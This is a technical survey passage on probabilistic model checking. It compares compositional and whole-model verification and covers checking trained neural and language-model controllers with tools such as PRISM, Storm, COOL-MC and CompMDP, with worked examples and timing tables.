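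The sizes of the linear programs explain most of this difference. In the consensus protocol, K affects only the coins, and the check of the processes uses nothing about the coins except a probability bound. With three processes and R = 4, the linear program therefore has 141,168 unknowns whether K is 2 or 20, while the whole model grows from 150 million states to two billion.

The linear program for the last Zeroconf model in the table has 166,203 unknowns, and the whole model has only 14 times as many states. Solving a linear program takes much longer per unknown than PRISM's iterative methods take per state. Total time divided by size was about 2.6 milliseconds per unknown for the split check and 0.06 milliseconds per state for the whole-model check. At those rates, the split check would be faster only if the linear program were more than about 46 times smaller than the whole model. For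 the consensus model with 150 million states, the linear program was more than 1,000 times smaller.

#### How tight the bounds are

The consensus bounds match the whole-model results in all eight cases where both checks finished. The Zeroconf bounds are valid but often much too high. For K = 8, the split check proves an error probability of at most 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 9,500 times the whole-model value.

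Going from two probes to four reduces the error probability by a factor of about 27, but the split bound is so loose that it stays at 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. A designer who chose the number of probes from the split results alone might conclude that the extra probes were useless.

A more detailed assumption could give a tighter bound but would make the linear program larger. If the requirement were an error probability below 10⁻³, the loose bound would be good enough and the split check would be about five times as fast.

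### Learned assumptions for probabilistic modules

These running times exclude the work of writing the assumptions. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automated that step with a version of the L* learning algorithm in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (2010). L* proposes an automaton A. The model checker computes which probability bounds on A would be enough to prove the goal, then tests whether the other module satisfies one of them.

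The search can fail even when the property is true, partly because the underlying rule is incomplete. Membership queries can also mislead L*, because each one tests a single sequence of actions. In the earlier coin-and-guesser example, announcing either "heads" or "tails" matches the coin half the time, so both sequences pass if the permitted probability of a match is 1/2. But an assumption that allows both lets a scheduler wait for the coin and match it every time. When L* gets stuck, the program reports the best upper and lower bounds found so far.

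In the 2010 experiments, the program found a suitable assumption for all fourteen models. This is little evidence of how it would do on systems in general, because Feng and colleagues chose case studies that suited the rule. The lower bounds on the probability of success were exact wherever a whole-model result was available. The upper bounds were often less useful, and for the consensus protocol they were always 1.

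*Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2011) gives a fuller comparison with PRISM. It adds a model of software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which an arbiter decides which program threads may use shared resources such as the antennas and drive motors. A message withdrawing permission occasionally gets lost, and the requirement is that the rover never has permission to drive and communicate at the same time. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

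| Model | States in the module that the assumption describes | States in the assumption | Queries by L* | Learning and split check (s) | Whole check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server, 7 clients, one faulty | 64 | 9 | 1,302 | 484.6 | 0.08 |
| Sensor network, 3 sensors | 10,662 | 3 | 19 | 4.6 | 2.01 |
| Mars rover, 2 threads, 5 resources | 427,363 | 4 | 116 | 31.8 | 1.96 |
| Consensus, 2 processes, R = 4, K = 4 | 431,649 | 12 | 2,125 | 413.2 | 2.59 |
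| Consensus, 2 processes, R = 3, K = 20 | 3,217 | 6 | 154 | 24.2 | 108.1 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, R = 3, K = 20 | 38,193 | 11 | 477 | 438.9 | over 24 hours |

The whole-model check was faster for thirteen of the fifteen models, all except those in the last two rows. Feng and colleagues caution that their tool was a prototype and PRISM was highly optimised, so some of the gap reflects software quality.

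A split check can be much slower than a whole-model check even when the assumption is small. In the fourth row, a twelve-state assumption replaces a module with 431,649 states, yet the split check took about 160 times as long. L* made 2,125 queries to learn that assumption. To match PRISM's 2.59 seconds, the program would have had to answer each query in about a millisecond.

Feng and colleagues also tried NL*, a related algorithm that learns nondeterministic automata. These can be exponentially smaller than the deterministic automata that L* learns, but they were never smaller in the experiments. NL* was slower in most cases and ran out of memory on one rover model. It was faster on several of the larger models, including the one in the fourth row, where it took 103 seconds instead of 413.

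#### More than two parts

In the rover experiments above, one part contained all the user threads and the other contained the arbiter. The first part therefore grew exponentially with the number of threads, as in the two-way splits that Cobleigh and colleagues studied. With three threads and five resources, the method ran out of memory.

Feng and colleagues then made each thread a separate part and learned a chain of assumptions. Checking the same model this way took 30 seconds, compared with 48 for the whole-model check. The chained check took 123 seconds with four threads and about 65 minutes with five, while PRISM ran out of memory checking either model whole. Each assumption needed only four states.

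Dividing the system further does not completely remove the growth in running time. Adding the fifth thread increased the time by a factor of about 32, and the rover's actual software has eleven threads and fifteen resources. A chain can also be slower than a whole-model check. With seven clients that can all fail, the chain took 165 seconds, while the whole-model check took 1.7 seconds.

Richer assumptions could make more properties provable, but they are harder to check. Feng (2013), in *On Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, developed two further methods with complete rules. One may never finish, because its assumptions require a comparison between automata that is undecidable. Feng reports that the methods learn small assumptions but can require a lot of computation.

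### When splitting pays

A rough calculation helps to reconcile these results. Suppose two modules have m₁ and m₂ states, and a fraction r of the pairs can actually occur. A whole-model check then covers r · m₁ · m₂ states. If the assumption has a states and the program has to repeat the two split checks q times before it finds one that works, the split approach covers about

q · a · (m₁ + m₂)

states. With 10,000 states in each module and a ten-state assumption, one split check covers 200,000 states. If the assumption is known in advance, splitting covers fewer states whenever more than 0.2 per cent of the pairs can occur. If finding it takes a hundred attempts, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. With a thousand attempts, splitting cannot win.

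The calculation assumes that every state takes the same time to check, but the time per state varies. Linear programming adds time to a split probabilistic check, and decision diagrams can make a whole-model check much faster than its state count suggests. This may be why PRISM did so well on the client-server models, whose many similar clients suit a compressed representation.

The consensus protocol suits split checking in almost every respect. Its coins have complicated internal behaviour, but the processes depend on very little of it. The coins are also independent of each other, and people who understood the algorithm chose where to divide it. In the pipeline, almost every module depends on values the others produce, so Henzinger and colleagues had to invent a simpler description of those values before splitting helped.

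Finding a good division automatically is hard. Zhu, He and colleagues call it a "vexing problem" in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Nam and Alur group the variables so that few connections cross between modules. This is a reasonable heuristic, but even a single connection can require a large assumption, as in the earlier example of a module that counts 1,000 ticks.

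The results also depend on which systems are tested. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* notes that splitting can greatly reduce the computation needed, and that checking the whole model is sometimes infeasible. The consensus results support both statements. They show how much splitting can help on a suitable system, while the study by Cobleigh and colleagues better indicates how often an automatic two-way split helps on systems that weren't chosen to suit it. Neither provides a success rate for engineering projects in general.

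The running times are old, and improvements since then could favour either approach. On the consensus model with two billion states, PRISM's hybrid engine would need roughly 32 to 65 gigabytes for its arrays, far more than the 2010 test machine could hold. A large workstation today could hold them, although the calculation might still take days. Split checks could also be faster now, because multi-objective value iteration can replace the slow linear programs, and a language model that guesses a good assumption early could avoid many of the queries that L* makes.

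### From protocols to learned controllers

None of the systems in these experiments contains a neural network, but a network can sometimes have the same role as the coins in the consensus protocol. For example, a conventional safety module might override a trained controller whenever a vehicle gets too close to an obstacle. If the override works whatever the controller does, the check of the override can leave out the network.

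The savings are harder to get when safety depends on the controller's individual decisions. The consensus processes use each coin once per round, while a controller typically reads the state and issues a command at every step. An assumption about the controller may have to specify which commands it can issue in each state. If the trained policy follows no simple pattern, that assumption could be almost as large as a table of the policy.

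The whole-model check may also be easier than the size of the environment suggests, because a trained policy can make many states unreachable. This makes r smaller in the calculation above and reduces the benefit of splitting. A timing comparison on the full MDP could therefore overstate that benefit for a particular trained controller.

Retraining could favor split checks over whole-model checks, because the engineer can reuse an assumption for every new version of the controller that satisfies it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both timed single verifications of fixed designs, so their results don't measure this saving.

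## Experiments that check a trained policy inside a model of its environment

If the environment has finitely many states, a program can check a trained controller without any assumption about how it behaves, simply by running the network in each state it can reach. Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor of two cells. In each cell it can drive slowly, which leads to a crash with probability 0.01, or fast, which leads to a crash with probability 0.1. A trained network picks "slow" in the first cell and "fast" in the second. COOL-MC, the tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, would build the induced Markov chain like this:

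1. It runs the network in the first cell and gets "slow". It adds the two states that "slow" can lead to, the second cell (probability 0.99) and "crashed" (0.01). It ignores "fast".
2. It runs the network in the second cell and gets "fast". It adds the state "out" (0.9) and another transition to "crashed" (0.1).
3. There are no further cells, so it passes the chain to Storm.

Storm then finds a crash probability of 0.1 from the second cell and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109 from the first.

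Checking the MDP without the network gives the range of crash probabilities over all policies, from 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 for always driving slowly to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for always driving fast. If the requirement allowed a crash probability of 0.2, every policy would meet it, so nobody would need to check the network or any retrained version. If the limit were 0.05, some policies would meet it, but this network, with a crash probability of 0.109, would not.

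The 2022 paper that introduced the tool, *COOL-MC*, also covers controllers that cannot tell some states apart. In each state, the tool can allow every action that the network would pick in any state that looks the same to the controller. If the deployed robot had a cheaper sensor that could not tell the two corridor cells apart, the tool would allow both speeds in both cells, and the result would be the full range from 0.0199 to 0.19. The paper's own example is a taxi without an exact fuel gauge, where the tool treats fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 as one and computes the best and worst case.

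*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the construction to networks that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. If the network drives fast with probability 0.2 in each cell, it crashes in a cell with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028, and in the corridor with probability 1 − 0.972², or about 0.055. An older shortcut, which checks only the most probable action in each state, would give 0.0199, just over a third of the correct value. The accurate method can need a much larger chain, because many such networks give every action at least a small probability, and the chain then contains every state that any policy could reach.

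An engineer can also use the finished chain to study why a policy acts as it does. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a treatment policy on a model derived from about 17,000 patient records. Gross combined PCTL queries with methods that measure each input's influence, and found that the policy relied mostly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition, a weakness that standard evaluation had not revealed.

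### How much smaller the chain is

Fixing the policy removes the states that can be reached only through choices it doesn't make. Suppose the corridor has 20 cells and the state records which of two speeds was chosen in each. There are 2²⁰ possible complete records, about a million, but a fixed policy that doesn't randomise produces only one. If the state instead records which of 20 doors along the corridor are open, all 2²⁰ combinations remain, because the policy doesn't affect the doors.

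The 2022 experiments, run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, include both cases. James Bond and Crazy Climber are models of Atari games. In the collision models, the controller must avoid two obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain | Time to build the chain (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 |
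| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 | 175 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 |

The chain has less than 1 per cent of the MDP's states for the stock market and about 94 per cent for the collision models. The three collision chains have exactly 100³, 121³ and 144³ states, which are the numbers of ways to place the controller and two obstacles on each grid, so the policy apparently ruled out none of these placements. It did cut the number of transitions by a factor of four, which was enough for Storm to check the 10 × 10 chain even though it ran out of memory on the corresponding MDP.

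The largest chain Storm checked in these experiments was the 11 × 11 one, with 1.77 million states. COOL-MC built the 12 × 12 chain, but the check failed. A computer with more memory could handle larger chains, but not many more obstacles. Building the 10 × 10 chain took about 3 milliseconds per state, far longer than checking it. A third obstacle would multiply its number of states by 100, and at the same speed, building the chain alone would take three and a half days.

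### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

The checker uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't matter where the weights came from. In the November 2026 study of weight-space programming, Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write every weight of small policy networks as numbers in their answers, instead of training the networks.

This is possible because simple networks can represent rules exactly. Write relu(z) for the larger of z and 0, the function that each neuron applies to its input. For a whole-number input f and a constant c,

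relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

equals 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore test whether the fuel level is at least 4, and a neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests into a rule.

The language model wrote a network from the PRISM model and the requirement. In an optional second step, it received the states where the network's action was not optimal and edited the weights. Storm then checked the network. If the requirement failed, the language model received the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and tried again.

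In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network was already within 0.0001 of the best probability any policy can achieve. Six of those networks controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs. Gross then checked them, unchanged, on a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two models behave identically until the second job is done, so the failures came from states that the first check did not need to cover, and no check of the two-job model, however exact, could have revealed them.

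The study also tested a stricter requirement. The taxi had to complete both jobs, and until then it could never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

`P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]`

All six runs ended with a network that met the requirement. In one run, the first network met it although it selected the optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. The repair step raised this figure to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the checker returned the probability to 1.

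Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts every state equally, even those that never arise when the network is in control. One wrong action in a state that every run passes through can make every run fail. An engineer who repaired a controller using a dataset and measured only its accuracy would have deployed the broken version.

The study is stronger evidence for checking than for the feedback loop, since only one of the 24 runs needed a repair based on the checker's result. The tasks were also small, with at most 16,496 states and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and Gross notes that the language models' training data may have included the publicly available PRISM models. The most common problem was miscounting, with a few rows too many or too few in a weight matrix in 38 of 95 answers. A simple validation step caught these errors before Storm ran.

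### Language models that choose the actions

A language model can also act as the policy itself. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to this case. For each reachable state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current state, sends it to the language model, and extracts an action from the reply. The rest of the construction stays the same.

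The experiments tested five small open language models. One task was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. With four of the models, the player fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. With the fifth, Mistral 7B, the player never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because the goal is at least six moves from the start and the policy's Markov chain had only four states. This policy would have failed an "until" requirement, which demands that the player reach the goal and stay out of the water on the way.

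Running the language model took most of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The trained network needed less than a second for the whole chain. On the stock-market task, DeepSeek-R1 reached the five-hour limit.

These failure rates are weak evidence about the much stronger language models of late 2026, but two limits of the method apply to those models too. The first concerns randomness. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, and their result applies only to that seed, the prompt wording and the program that extracts the action. Verifying a language model that samples its replies would require the probabilities of those replies, which the software they used did not provide.

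The other limit is that the policy's only input is the current state, while most language-model agents also receive a record of what they have done so far. To check such an agent, the modeller would have to include that history in the state. Two runs that reach the same cell by different routes would then be in different states, so the number of states could grow exponentially with the length of the routes.

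*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the text a language model generates, treating generation as a Markov chain. If each step adds one token, roughly a short word, even two candidates per step lead to about a billion different texts after 30 steps.

### Controllers with continuous inputs

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program cannot check the states one at a time. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the state space into finitely many cells, pick a representative point in each, and compute the probabilities of moving between cells. This produces a finite MDP, or an interval model in one variant.

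A representative point can be misleading when a neural network chooses the actions, because the network may act differently elsewhere in the same cell. Some methods therefore use a neural network verifier, the kind of tool used to check single decisions, to find every action the network could choose anywhere in the cell. The model allows any of these actions, and the worst case over all choices is an upper bound on the failure probability.

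Suppose the first cell of the corridor is a metre long, and the network drives slowly if it starts in the first 90 centimetres and fast if it starts further along. Both actions are possible in this cell, so its bound is 0.19. Splitting the cell at 90 centimetres lowers the bound for the longer piece to 0.109, because the same network is now described more precisely.

#### Aircraft collision avoidance

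*Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large table. In earlier work, replacing such a table with networks reduced the storage needed by a factor of 1,000.

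There is one network for each of nine possible previous advisories. Each has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and takes four inputs: the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds, and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the model, the aircraft responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

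For each cell c, the program computes

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)).

Here A(c) contains the actions that the network could choose somewhere in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, and Cᵢ contains every cell that outcome could reach from some point in c. Each maximum can make the bound too high. The outer one uses the worst action in A(c), even if the network chooses it only in a small part of c, and the inner one uses the worst cell in Cᵢ.

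The program reduces both errors by splitting cells. Before computing any probabilities, it splits cells in which the network could choose more than one action. During the computation, it also splits cells from which the same outcome could lead to cells with very different failure probabilities. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a simplified version, in which the other aircraft always starts in a steep descent.

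| Cells that the program splits | Final number of cells | Time (s) | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| several possible actions | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| also: next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| also: next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| also: next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| also: actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

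The networks are the same in every row. The bound of 1.0 is correct but gives no information about the controller. Dividing the whole space into the smallest cells would have taken 236 million cells.

The computation on the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0473 if both are in level flight and at most 0.0605 in all cases. Simulations and a check of the original table gave slightly lower values with a similar pattern, so the bounds seem fairly tight. The 0.0605 figure is for the worst starting point and a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot's response, so it is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary traffic. The method also revealed an error in how the networks had been generated.

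The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Four inputs were manageable, but Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale to inputs such as images, for which the analyst needs a substitute for the network.

#### Faults and random choices

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar abstraction for controllers with unreliable hardware. In their model, a command may fail to execute, or may execute twice, with a known probability. They divided each region of states into parts in which the network picks a single action, and made each part a choice in a finite MDP. They proved that the true probability of failing within k steps is never higher than the maximum in this MDP. This bound holds because every state in a region belongs to one of its parts, so one of the choices always covers what the real system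 does. They tested the method on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum.

A network that randomises is harder to abstract, since its probabilities can differ at every point in a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this with interval models. The network computes a number z for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to eᶻ. An optimisation program finds the largest and smallest z for each action within a region. If there are two actions and both z values lie between 0 and 1, each action's probability lies between 1/(1 + e) and e/(1 + e), or about 0.27 and 0.73. The method splits a region again if its intervals are too wide.

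The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. For a bouncing ball that the controller must keep in motion, the method proved a failure probability of 0 over 20 steps. For a pendulum, it proved a bound of 0.057 over six steps in about 70 minutes. For a car following another, the bounds over seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the program split them. All of these bounds hold for the same network, so its failure probability is at most 0.031. An analyst who had tried only the setting that gave 0.62 might have rejected the controller unnecessarily.

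The main weakness is the small number of steps. These were typically the longest runs the method could handle within three hours, and a real controller makes far more than seven decisions. Better hardware and newer network verifiers would allow longer runs, but the regions still multiply with every step and every added variable.

### Certificates

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes another approach to continuous systems, in which proofs use a certificate instead of cells. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state and meets conditions that imply the requirement. To bound the failure probability, the function V must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every failure state, and must have an expected value that does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever failing is then at most the value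 of V at the start.

In the corridor, V could be 0.15 in the first cell, 0.12 in the second, 0 outside and 1 after a crash. The network drives slowly in the first cell, so the expected next value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.12 = 0.1288, which is below 0.15. It drives fast in the second cell, where the expected next value is 0.1, which is below 0.12. The average value over all runs therefore starts at 0.15 and cannot rise. Each crashed run has a value of 1, so at most 15 per cent of runs can crash. This bound is looser than the exact probability of 0.109, but proving it takes only one inequality per cell. If retraining made the network drive fast in the first cell, the expected next value there would be 0.208 and the certificate would fail.

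For larger systems, V can be a neural network. A program trains it on sampled states, and a solver then searches the whole state space for a point that violates one of the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, the bound holds for runs of any length, which cannot be established by the methods that check a fixed number of steps.

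Abate sees certificates as a way to reduce state explosion, because they need no finite model. But the solver must still handle two networks and the equations of motion over a continuous space. In their survey of verification methods, Marzari and colleagues conclude that such approaches shift the burden of verification without removing it. If training never finds a valid certificate, the system may still be safe.

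### Bounds from samples

The survey classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many, and how strong their guarantees are. Only three tools in its table cover more than one decision. The induced chain, the cell-based bounds and the certificates all cover more than one decision.

"Probabilistic" can mean two things here. COOL-MC computes a probability that is correct for the model, apart from numerical error. A sampling method also gives a number, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Searching for failures without any such guarantee is weaker still, because it can find errors but cannot show that there are none. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this falsification in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

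Marzari and Marchesini (2026) developed RNN-ProVe, a sampling method for networks with a memory, in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Such a network stores a list of numbers, its hidden state, which summarises what it has observed so far, so the same observation can lead to different actions. For a given situation, RNN-ProVe estimates the share of possible hidden states in which the network picks an undesired action.

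Most lists of numbers are not hidden states that could ever occur. The program therefore records the hidden states that arise during training and trains a classifier to recognise plausible ones. It then draws lists at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how often the network misbehaves. By a standard inequality, about

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

accepted samples are enough for the sampling error to stay below ε with probability 1 − δ. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

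On a 4 × 4 navigation task, an exact calculation found undesired actions in 1.44 per cent of the hidden states and took 223 seconds. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42 per cent in 0.03 seconds, with a margin of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87 per cent because most of the samples were impossible. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact calculation did not finish in 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second. Its estimate was 0.79 per cent with a margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the guaranteed range is 0 to 3.4 per cent.

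The margin includes the classifier's error rate on test data, but it may still be too small. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64 per cent of the test data and accepted about 13 per cent of the random samples. If it made errors at the same rate on the random samples, and every error was a wrong acceptance, about an eighth of the accepted hidden states would be impossible. The estimate could then be off by far more than 2.61 points.

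Even a perfect estimate would cover less than the induced chain does. It applies to one decision in a given situation and counts all plausible hidden states equally, although some may arise much more often than others in use. Marzari and Marchesini also say that the method is less effective when undesired actions are extremely rare. In the earlier example of the controller and the device, the failure probability for the rare omissions was 0.0002, which is smaller than even the classifier's error rate of 0.03 per cent (0.0003) on the smallest grid.

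## Experiments with controllers trained and verified in parts

Many tasks consist of parts that run one after another, such as a delivery robot crossing several rooms or a racing car taking a series of bends. The robot is in only one room at a time, so the total number of states is the sum of the states in each room, whereas the numbers multiply when modules run side by side. Long tasks are still difficult because a single network may not learn the whole route and most checks of continuous systems cover only short runs. An engineer can avoid both problems by training and checking a separate controller for each part, but then needs a way to combine the results.

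### Exit probabilities

The usual summary of a room lists the probability that the robot leaves through each exit, given the entrance it used. These probabilities may add up to less than one, because the robot may crash or get stuck. Suppose room one has a left and a right door into room two, and an engineer has trained two policies for room one.

| Policy in room one | Leaves by the left door | Leaves by the right door | Leaves at all | Overall success if room two succeeds with 0.9 from the left and 0.6 from the right | Overall success if room two succeeds with 0.9 from both |
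|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.798 | 0.882 |

The first result for A is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.81. Policy A is better if the chance of success from the right door is less than 10/13 (about 77 per cent) of the chance from the left. Otherwise, B is at least as good. So no single score for room one can be used to identify the better policy for every possible room two.

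A Pareto curve keeps information that a single score loses. It contains every combination of exit probabilities for which no policy can raise one probability without lowering another. Choosing between policies A and B at random gives the points on the line between them. Suppose a policy C leaves by the left door with probability 0.74 and by the right with probability 0.20. Neither A nor B alone beats C on both doors, but choosing A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise gives 0.74 and 0.228. C is therefore never needed, and the corners of the curve are enough to generate the rest of it.

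If one fixed network controls the room, each entrance has only one set of exit probabilities. The curve matters when there is still a choice to make, such as which of several trained policies to run.

### String diagrams

Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, describe such tasks in a graphical notation from category theory, where each box is an MDP with entrances and exits. One operation connects the exits of a box to the entrances of the next, possibly in both directions, and another puts two boxes side by side without connecting them. Their tool, CompMDP, computes the exit probabilities and expected rewards of each box under every memoryless policy. It discards any policy that another policy matches or exceeds on all of these values, then combines the rest.

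On a laptop, CompMDP solved models with 10⁸ to 10⁹ states in 6 to 130 seconds. Watanabe and colleagues compared it with PRISM on two large models. CompMDP took 22 and 14 seconds, while PRISM did not finish either within 20 minutes. Much of CompMDP's speed comes from solving repeated parts only once. For example, one model is a patrol through a neighbourhood of buildings with identical floors and rooms, and the tool solves each kind of room once. When the researchers gave identical parts two or three times as many different names, which prevented some of the reuse, the time rose from 21 seconds to 42 and 83 seconds respectively. The tool would benefit much less in a neighbourhood where every room was different.

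Dividing a model too finely can also slow down model checking. For a model that sends 50 batches of 100 packets, CompMDP took one to three seconds when each batch was a part, but it exceeded the time limit when each state was a part. PRISM took about a minute on the whole model.

CompMDP has to go through all the policies of a part, and a room with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ of them. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, approximate the curve instead, using multi-objective model checking:

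1. The program gives each exit a weight and finds the policy with the largest weighted sum of exit probabilities. With weights of 0.6 for the left door and 0.4 for the right, A scores 0.54 and B 0.532, so it finds A. With equal weights, it finds B.
2. The policy's exit probabilities are a point that the robot can achieve. Since no policy has a larger weighted sum, the program can also rule out everything beyond a straight line through that point.
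3. It tries other weights until the achieved points and the ruled-out region are closer together than a chosen tolerance.
4. It replaces the room with a tiny "shortcut" MDP, in which each entrance has one action per corner of the curve, leading straight to the exits.
5. It connects the shortcut MDPs and solves the result. The achieved points give a lower bound on the best probability of success, and the corners of the region not yet ruled out give an upper bound.

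The table shows some of the timings, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory.

| Model | States | Whole check (s) | Split check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 10 large rooms | 110,000 | 1 | 22 |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 | 22 |
| Chain of 4,000 large rooms | 42 million | out of memory | 22 |
| One-way grid of 250 × 250 large rooms | 660 million | out of memory | 141 |
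| Two-way grid of 100 × 100 small rooms | 850,000 | 19 | over 900 |

The chains all take 22 seconds because they consist of the same few kinds of room, whose curves the program stores and reuses. In the two-way grid, a room can have four exits, so its curve is a surface in four dimensions that may need very many corners. Watanabe and colleagues report difficulties with more than three exits. An exit here is a single state, so a door that the robot can pass through at ten different speeds counts as ten exits.

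These benchmarks are better evidence of speed than of precision. For the grid with 660 million states, the upper and lower bounds were only 3 × 10⁻²⁴ apart. Standard 64-bit numbers can differ by that little only if both are tiny, so the robot's best chance of crossing that grid must have been below one in ten million.

Junges and Spaan (2022), in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, studied parts that have the same structure but different probabilities, such as a thousand similar rooms with more or less slippery floors. According to Watanabe and colleagues (2023), this method treats the probabilities as parameters and computes an interval guaranteed to contain the best expected reward. The method assumes that the best policy for a part on its own also belongs to the best overall policy. Policies A and B violate this assumption, which in practice limits each part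 to one exit. String diagrams do not need the assumption, but CompMDP cannot reuse one room's result for another if even a single probability differs.

### Errors along a chain

Small errors in the summaries can grow when the parts are combined. In an example from the 2024 paper, the first part leaves by one exit with probability 0.3 to 0.4 and by the other with 0.2 to 0.3. The second part succeeds with probability 0.7 to 0.75 from the first exit and 0.6 to 0.65 from the other. The overall probability of success is then between

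0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.33 and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.495.

The overall gap of 0.165 is larger than either part's gap. If the robot can only move forward and the program solves the combined shortcut MDPs exactly, the overall gap is at most the first part's gap times its number of exits, plus the second part's gap. Here, that bound is 2 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25.

There is no such limit if the robot can go back. Suppose a part reaches the goal with probability p, returns to the start with probability 0.99, and otherwise fails. The probability x of eventually reaching the goal satisfies x = p + 0.99x, so x = 100p. If the engineer knows only that p is between 0.001 and 0.009, x could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a range 100 times as wide.

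The errors can also cancel out, for example if the best route avoids the room with the poor estimate. The tolerance has to suit the task. For a one-way grid of dice games with 330 million states, a tolerance of 10⁻² for each part gave an overall gap of 1, which is uninformative. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ reduced the gap to 0.0007, and the check still took only 88 seconds.

Even exact guarantees weaken over a long chain. If each of 100 rooms has a proven success probability of 0.99, the guarantee for the whole route is only about 0.37. Raising it to 0.99 would require about 0.9999 for each room.

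### Networks trained for separate parts

Compositional reinforcement learning trains a separate policy for each part. In the method of Neary and colleagues (2022), as Watanabe and colleagues describe it, each policy has one intended exit, and leaving by any other counts as an error. A single success probability then describes each part, so the engineer can turn an overall requirement into a target for each part. For example, three parts in a row meet a requirement of 0.95 if each succeeds with probability at least about 0.983. However, the method ignores successes through other exits. With the left door as the intended exit, it would put policy A's overall probability of success at 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72, when it is actually 0.81.

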